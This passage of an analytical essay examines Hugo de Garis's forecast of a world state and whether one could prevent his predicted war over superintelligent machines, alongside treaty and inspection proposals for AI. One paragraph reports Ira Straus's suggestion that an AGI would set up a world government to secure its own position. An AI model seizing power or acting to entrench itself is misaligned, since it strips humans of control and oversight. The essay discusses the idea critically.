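De Garis expected space planes to carry a thousand people from New York to Beijing in a few hours. He thought that such fast travel, along with shared media and mass tourism, would lead people to compare customs and drop the inferior ones, and that billions would come to hold the same ideas. World opinion would become "overpowering" because citizens and their leaders would reconsider a government policy if they learned that 95 percent of other countries opposed it.

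The war in Ukraine tested that last claim. In March 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia kept fighting, and SIPRI estimates that Russia spent 7.5 percent of its national income on its military in 2025.

Values have not converged as de Garis expected. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev examined surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries diverged from the rest. Values had become more similar among countries in the same region. These trends favor forming regional unions but make merging them harder.

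De Garis expected competition to push countries into ever larger blocs until one bloc covered the planet. He thought the United States would have to join with the thirty-odd other countries of the Americas, or with the European Union, or lose its place beside the "billion club" of China, India and the EU. The EU had only about half a billion people at the time. It had 27 members then and has 27 now, because Croatia joined in 2013 and Britain left in 2020. Its members have grown closer in some ways, notably by borrowing jointly on a large scale after the pandemic, and several countries are waiting to join. Half the members of South America's union suspended their participation in 2018. The United States has not merged with any other country or bloc, and it still has the world's largest economy in dollar terms.

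In the 2001 draft, de Garis stated the same idea as a general rule that advancing technology forces political units to grow. But the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argued in *The Size of Nations* (2003) that small states can thrive when trade is open, because they can sell to the whole world without joining a larger country. Competition also gives no motive for the final merger into a world state. Small blocs may unite against a bigger rival, but the last two blocs would have only each other to compete with, and they would be as likely to arm as to merge.

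### The case for a world state

The goal of a world state is much older than de Garis's work. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) imagined a war with atomic bombs that frightened the nations into forming one government. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1950 that by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism, or united under a single government that held all the major weapons. None of these had happened when the century ended. CWPS (2025), a group that supports world federation, traces the ideal to the Enlightenment and notes that its defenders came to see it as the only lasting alternative to extinction. Wells and Russell expected fear to unite humanity, whereas de Garis expected television, travel and prosperity to do so.

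Present-day supporters of a world state have a better argument than de Garis's. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi asks whether humanity can govern itself collectively when people depend so heavily on one another. Climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and poverty show how weak existing international institutions are and how unequally power is distributed among the world's people. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood because of other countries' emissions has no vote in those countries, and their governments can withdraw from a treaty. A democratic world state would give the farmer a vote and could enforce the result. Supporters see such a state as a way to extend self-government to decisions it does not now cover.

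This argument starts from shared problems, so it doesn't depend on English becoming the world's common language or on cultures converging. India and Switzerland are democracies with several official languages, so a state doesn't need a common culture. De Garis could have dropped the most doubtful steps in his account and still defended Globa as worth building, though he would have lost his reason for thinking it was coming.

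### Sovereignty, consent and the "monos"

Opponents, too, want to protect self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes a debate between the philosopher John Rawls and his cosmopolitan critics over two liberal commitments, to the individual and to freedom as collective self-determination. A world parliament might count every person equally and still let the rest of the planet outvote a whole people on matters such as abortion or religious schooling. A federation limited to weapons and the climate would leave most such laws to each country. Globa's powers over incomes, education and migration make the objection much harder to answer. Other critics fear a world tyranny that nobody could flee.

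The breadth of those powers also affects whether people would consent to them. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed people in 17 countries for a 2024 study and found considerable support for a world government when they described it as democratic and confined to global issues. That is encouraging for world federalists, but it doesn't show that people would support a planetary incomes policy. De Garis never mentions a referendum. He knew that nationalism, religion and inertia would stand in the way. His Globists were to overcome them by campaigning with their own flag and anthem, "pouring scorn on the nationalists" and jeering at national anthems, which would insult many of the people whose votes he needed.

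His contempt extends to anyone with a single culture. He called such people "monos" and people with several cultures "multis", and he predicted that multis would look down on monos "as inferior beings", much as city people look down on country bumpkins. Writing from experience, de Garis recalls in the draft that on his first day in London he felt he had entered an "unquestionably superior culture" to Australia's. He later moved to Brussels for the stimulus of several more cultures, learned French, German and Dutch, and loved it. He dismissed Japan as "too feudal, too fascist". Someone who ranks cultures this confidently can easily believe that the best customs will win and that everybody will recognize them. People in Japan or China might reasonably suspect that the global culture would not be their own.

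Convergence would also eliminate multis, because a child born into Globa would grow up with one language and one set of customs, and would have no different culture to move to.

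## Whether a world state could prevent the war

Globa was meant to abolish war, but de Garis did not present it as a way to prevent an artilect war in his 2001 draft, his 2008 paper or his 2011 essay. Over those ten years he grew more confident that a world government was coming but less confident that it would keep the peace.

### De Garis's three answers

In the glossary of the 2001 draft, de Garis promises that Globa "will banish major wars from the planet". The rest of the book predicts the deadliest war in history for the end of the 21st century. He never reconciles the two predictions, though his dates suggest one way to do it. He thought there would probably be no global government yet if the incident that turned the public against smart machines came before 2050.

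Globa's powers, as the glossary defines them, are also unsuited to preventing the war. It has a court to settle disputes between countries and an armed force to carry out the rulings, but Cosmists and Terrans would be citizens of the same countries. None of de Garis's eight scenarios for avoiding a catastrophe includes a world state. The nearest is the one in which the Terrans quickly kill a few million Cosmists, and he rejected it partly because the Cosmists would probably see the conflict coming first.

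By 2008 de Garis thought a global government "likely to exist by mid century". In his account of how the war starts, the Terrans take over this government in a worldwide coup and use it to begin their purge. He doesn't explain why they need a coup. If Terrans were a clear majority in a democratic world state, they could win an election and pass a ban. A coup makes more sense if the public divides evenly, as his audiences did, or if voters would accept a ban but not mass killing.

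Of the three, only the 2011 essay addresses the question directly. De Garis's long list of Globa's tasks ranges from nuclear disarmament to a raw materials policy but includes no policy on artilects. He asks only at the end whether Globa could cope with "two murderously opposed, very powerful ideologies". He finds it "not at all obvious" that a unified state would be strong enough, and he fears a "global civil war" that would kill billions. He writes that twentieth-century wars were largely nationalist, whereas this one would be about which species dominates. If he is right, abolishing nations would not remove the cause of the war.

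De Garis seems to have kept Globa and the artilect war apart afterwards. In the introduction to his 2012 interview with de Garis, Danaylov describes Globa as a product of the faster internet and does not connect it with preventing a war.

### Ending the arms race

The best argument for Globa as a remedy comes from de Garis's own account of military rivalry. In 2001 he described the United States and China as in a "pre-Globa" era, when neither could risk letting the other build smarter weapons. He predicted that within twenty years strategists in both capitals would be "pulling their hair out" over each other's progress. He was nearly right about the date. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI.

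He also explained how this rivalry would make public opposition ineffective. Terran protests might stop companies from making household machines smarter, but governments would protect their weapons laboratories and make them more secret as the protests grew. Cosmists under pressure in civilian jobs would move to these laboratories. Alarmed researchers would resign and the laboratories would favour applicants with Cosmist opinions, so the places building the most dangerous machines would become "hotbeds" of Cosmism. A world government would have no foreign rival to arm against, so it would have much less reason to pay for this work or hide it. Hamer (2019), who argues for an Earth federation, quotes Albert Einstein's similar view that new world wars were inevitable while states kept "separate armaments and armament secrets".

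Globa would also close the havens that make a national ban useless. De Garis expected the United Nations to try to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence, and he used Japan to show why this might fail. Japan has few raw materials, and he assumed it would depend heavily on selling robots and artificial brains. If Japan obeyed the ban while Korea or China did not, Korean or Chinese companies would catch up and take its customers, so Japan might have to refuse. Committed Cosmists would meanwhile move to countries that had no ban or enforced one badly. Terran governments might respond with an economic embargo. Under Globa's single law, companies in all three countries would face the same limit, and the Cosmists would have nowhere on Earth to move to.

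In the draft, though, the havens close even without Globa. Further incidents turn the remaining countries against artilects until probably every government has adopted Terran policies. The Cosmists form their secret society and leave for the asteroids only after that. Globa might make Terran policies universal sooner and with fewer embargoes, but de Garis's war begins after they are already universal.

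Globa's plan to scrap nuclear weapons may be a better reason to want a world state, although de Garis did not connect the plan with the artilect war. Even if Globa could not stop people fighting, it could remove the arsenals that now make billions of deaths possible. De Garis would answer that late in the century the two sides would have small weapons that are easy to hide, such as his molecular plagues. Nobody has built those weapons, and dismantling thousands of warheads would at least make a war on that scale harder to fight.

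### A place to decide, or a power to enforce

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research company Emerj, wants global coordination for a different purpose. Since 2013 he has argued that humanity needs to decide together what it should become, and how to get there without "horrendous, competitive, violent conflicts". In *AGI and International Conflict and Coordination*, Faggella (2020) interviewed de Garis about such conflicts and how to govern AI.

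De Garis's agenda for Globa does not include deciding whether to build artilects. A common forum could help by allowing compromises. For example, it could postpone artilects for twenty years, let both camps inspect the laboratories, and then reconsider. Terrans who could see what the Cosmists were building would have less reason to strike early. But de Garis thought the choice was binary and that the losing side would fight, so the forum would work only if most Cosmists could accept a delay and most Terrans could accept less than a permanent ban. Opinion surveys suggest that many ordinary people could accept such a compromise, but they offer little evidence about the committed minorities who would do the fighting.

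In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. The definition depends on power more than agreement, so a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Such an agency could end arms races and enforce a ban everywhere. But Globa would count as a singleton only if it could put down an armed revolt by Terrans or Cosmists, which de Garis doubted, so calling it a singleton doesn't show that it could prevent the war.

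### From world war to civil war

*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that a "world system of governance" would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction. It defines such a system as one that makes war between states much less likely and has the legitimate authority to resolve conflicts between its member communities. Such a system would deal with the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. It would do less about a dispute that divides every member community, because the people on each side would have no separate government to negotiate for them.

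Civil wars, such as the Taiping Rebellion, can also be as deadly as wars between states. In a 2003 study of civil wars between 1945 and 1999, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found that they were more likely in countries that were poor, unstable, newly independent or populous. Globa would be new and have more than eight billion people. If it ended poverty as promised, it would remove one large risk factor, though no one can safely extrapolate from existing countries to a state of that size.

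Federal limits, the usual answer to fears about a world state, fit this dispute badly. A federation can leave religious schooling to each country because one country's schools do not endanger another's, but it can't do the same with artilects, since Terrans believe that a machine built anywhere could kill everyone. The United States tried to contain its quarrel over slavery by letting each state decide. That arrangement broke down largely over whether to allow slavery in the new western territories, and the Civil War followed. Space would cause a similar dispute, since de Garis's Terrans would never let a Cosmist colony become independent.

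### One government to capture

A world state could also make it easier for a Terran coup like the one de Garis describes to put extremists in power everywhere. Suppose five governments can build or ban artilects, and each has a one in ten chance of falling to Terran extremists. If those chances are independent, the extremists have a one in 100,000 chance of capturing all five. If a single world government were as vulnerable as each of the five, their chance of capturing it would be one in ten.

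But dividing power makes a ban on artilects less reliable. If each of the five governments has a one in ten chance of letting somebody build an artilect, the chance that at least one will is about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for an equally reliable world government. The figures are invented and real governments influence each other, but the trade-off is real. Several governments protect people better than one does against a worldwide purge, but worse against a single reckless country. Globa will therefore appeal to people who fear artilects most but not to those who fear the Terrans most.

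A constitution could reduce the danger of a coup by splitting command of the armed forces among several regions, so that plotters who seized the capital would not control every soldier. But the regions would then have armies they could use in a civil war. A single strong army would deter regional revolts but give plotters more to gain from a coup.

### Policing the basement

Even an honest world government would have to enforce its ban on building artilects, including in basements if people could do the work there. De Garis thought that stopping such work would take a police state capable of "sniffing out the private homes" of suspected researchers. The Terrans he imagines threaten to execute or imprison for life anyone who exceeds the "globally legislated" limits.

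In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explained why such a police state might be very hard to remove if it covered the whole world. He argued that totalitarian governments are vulnerable because they have rivals. They can lose wars, and their subjects and even their leaders can see that people elsewhere are richer and freer. A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no better country for its people to compare it with.

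Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if the number fell to one. These are guesses, as he admitted, and nobody has data on world governments. But his mechanism is plausible, and it is especially troubling in a state that has already built the equipment to watch every home.

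Globa's defenders can reply that, as long as training AI takes huge data centres, a federation could monitor a few hundred buildings and a handful of chip factories. It would need inspectors with a right of entry, but it would not need a secret police.

This reply may hold for only about a decade. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving roughly every eight months, because researchers kept finding more efficient methods. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only ten in about nine years, even if chips got no faster. A world government could slow the trend by banning research into more efficient training, but it would again have to watch people as well as buildings, because the ideas can be stored on a laptop.

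### Whether it would come in time

By de Garis's dates, Globa would come decades before the war. But capable AI has arrived sooner than he expected, while democracy and regional unions have fallen behind his forecast.

Others who favour world government expect to wait even longer. *The Time of Perils* puts it one or two centuries away. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, recommends small steps on a path to 2100, beginning with closer cooperation between regulators. He writes that the international dimension is "where every solution stumbles". In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney predicts that nuclear weapons will lead either to a catastrophic war or to an authoritative world government. He told the World Government Research Network that the traditional paths to a world state are closed. Conquest was the most common way to build large states, but today an attempt to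 conquer a nuclear power could destroy the conqueror.

The prospect of a world state could even speed up the race to build artilects. A government that expected Globa to ban them would have a reason to finish its own first, and Cosmists would have a reason to hurry or hide. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The plan failed because the two countries did not trust each other enough to accept an authority that was meant to make such trust unnecessary, and both went on to build thousands of warheads.

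Ira Straus suggests in an essay for CWPS that the world state might come after the machines. He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with humanlike abilities across most tasks, is likely to set up a world government itself, to stabilize the world and secure its own position. This would solve the problem of timing, but no Terran would accept it, because Terrans would be living under the machines they had wanted to prevent.

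### Treaties instead of a state

If Globa is likely to come too late, its most useful functions might still be possible without a world state. Elias Carayannis and John Draper proposed in 2022 that all countries sign a universal peace treaty before superintelligence arrives. They feared that a country might use superintelligence to seize control of the world, or that it might wage war on its own behalf. Their treaty shares Globa's aim of ending war between states and would leave every government in place, but it lacks a force to punish countries that violate it. Most of the world's governments renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and the years after it, yet the Second World War began in 1939. A treaty between states also would not bind Cosmists and Terrans.

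A treaty on the machines themselves would address the cause of the war more directly. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used in training, tracked AI chips and banned the most dangerous research. Like Globa, the coalition would apply the same rule to both rivals, and Japan would not lose customers to Korea or China if those countries also joined. The halt is meant to last until development can proceed safely, which gives Cosmists more reason to wait than a permanent ban would. But the coalition would have no government above its members, so either superpower could leave and restart the race.

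Arms control has a mixed record without a world state. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade, but more than sixty years later only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors and American security guarantees are part of the reason. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge programme to make such weapons. An AI treaty would be easier to check than a ban on germs as long as training needs large buildings, but it would be harder to check once training can be done without them.

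Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, doubts that agreements alone would be enough. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, he argues that a global governance system would have to enforce them, and warns that creating a treaty and the system could take ten, twenty or more years. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026), he adds that poor coordination could lead to conflicts over AGI that escalate into warfare. His proposal would give an international body one of Globa's powers, enforcement, without its taxes, currency or incomes policy.

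In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency could have Globa's worldwide reach and start decades earlier. But inspection would fall short of the ban de Garis expected the United Nations to attempt. The atomic agency also has no army or police, so it refers violations to the UN Security Council. The council can order sanctions or force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so neither would have to stop building.
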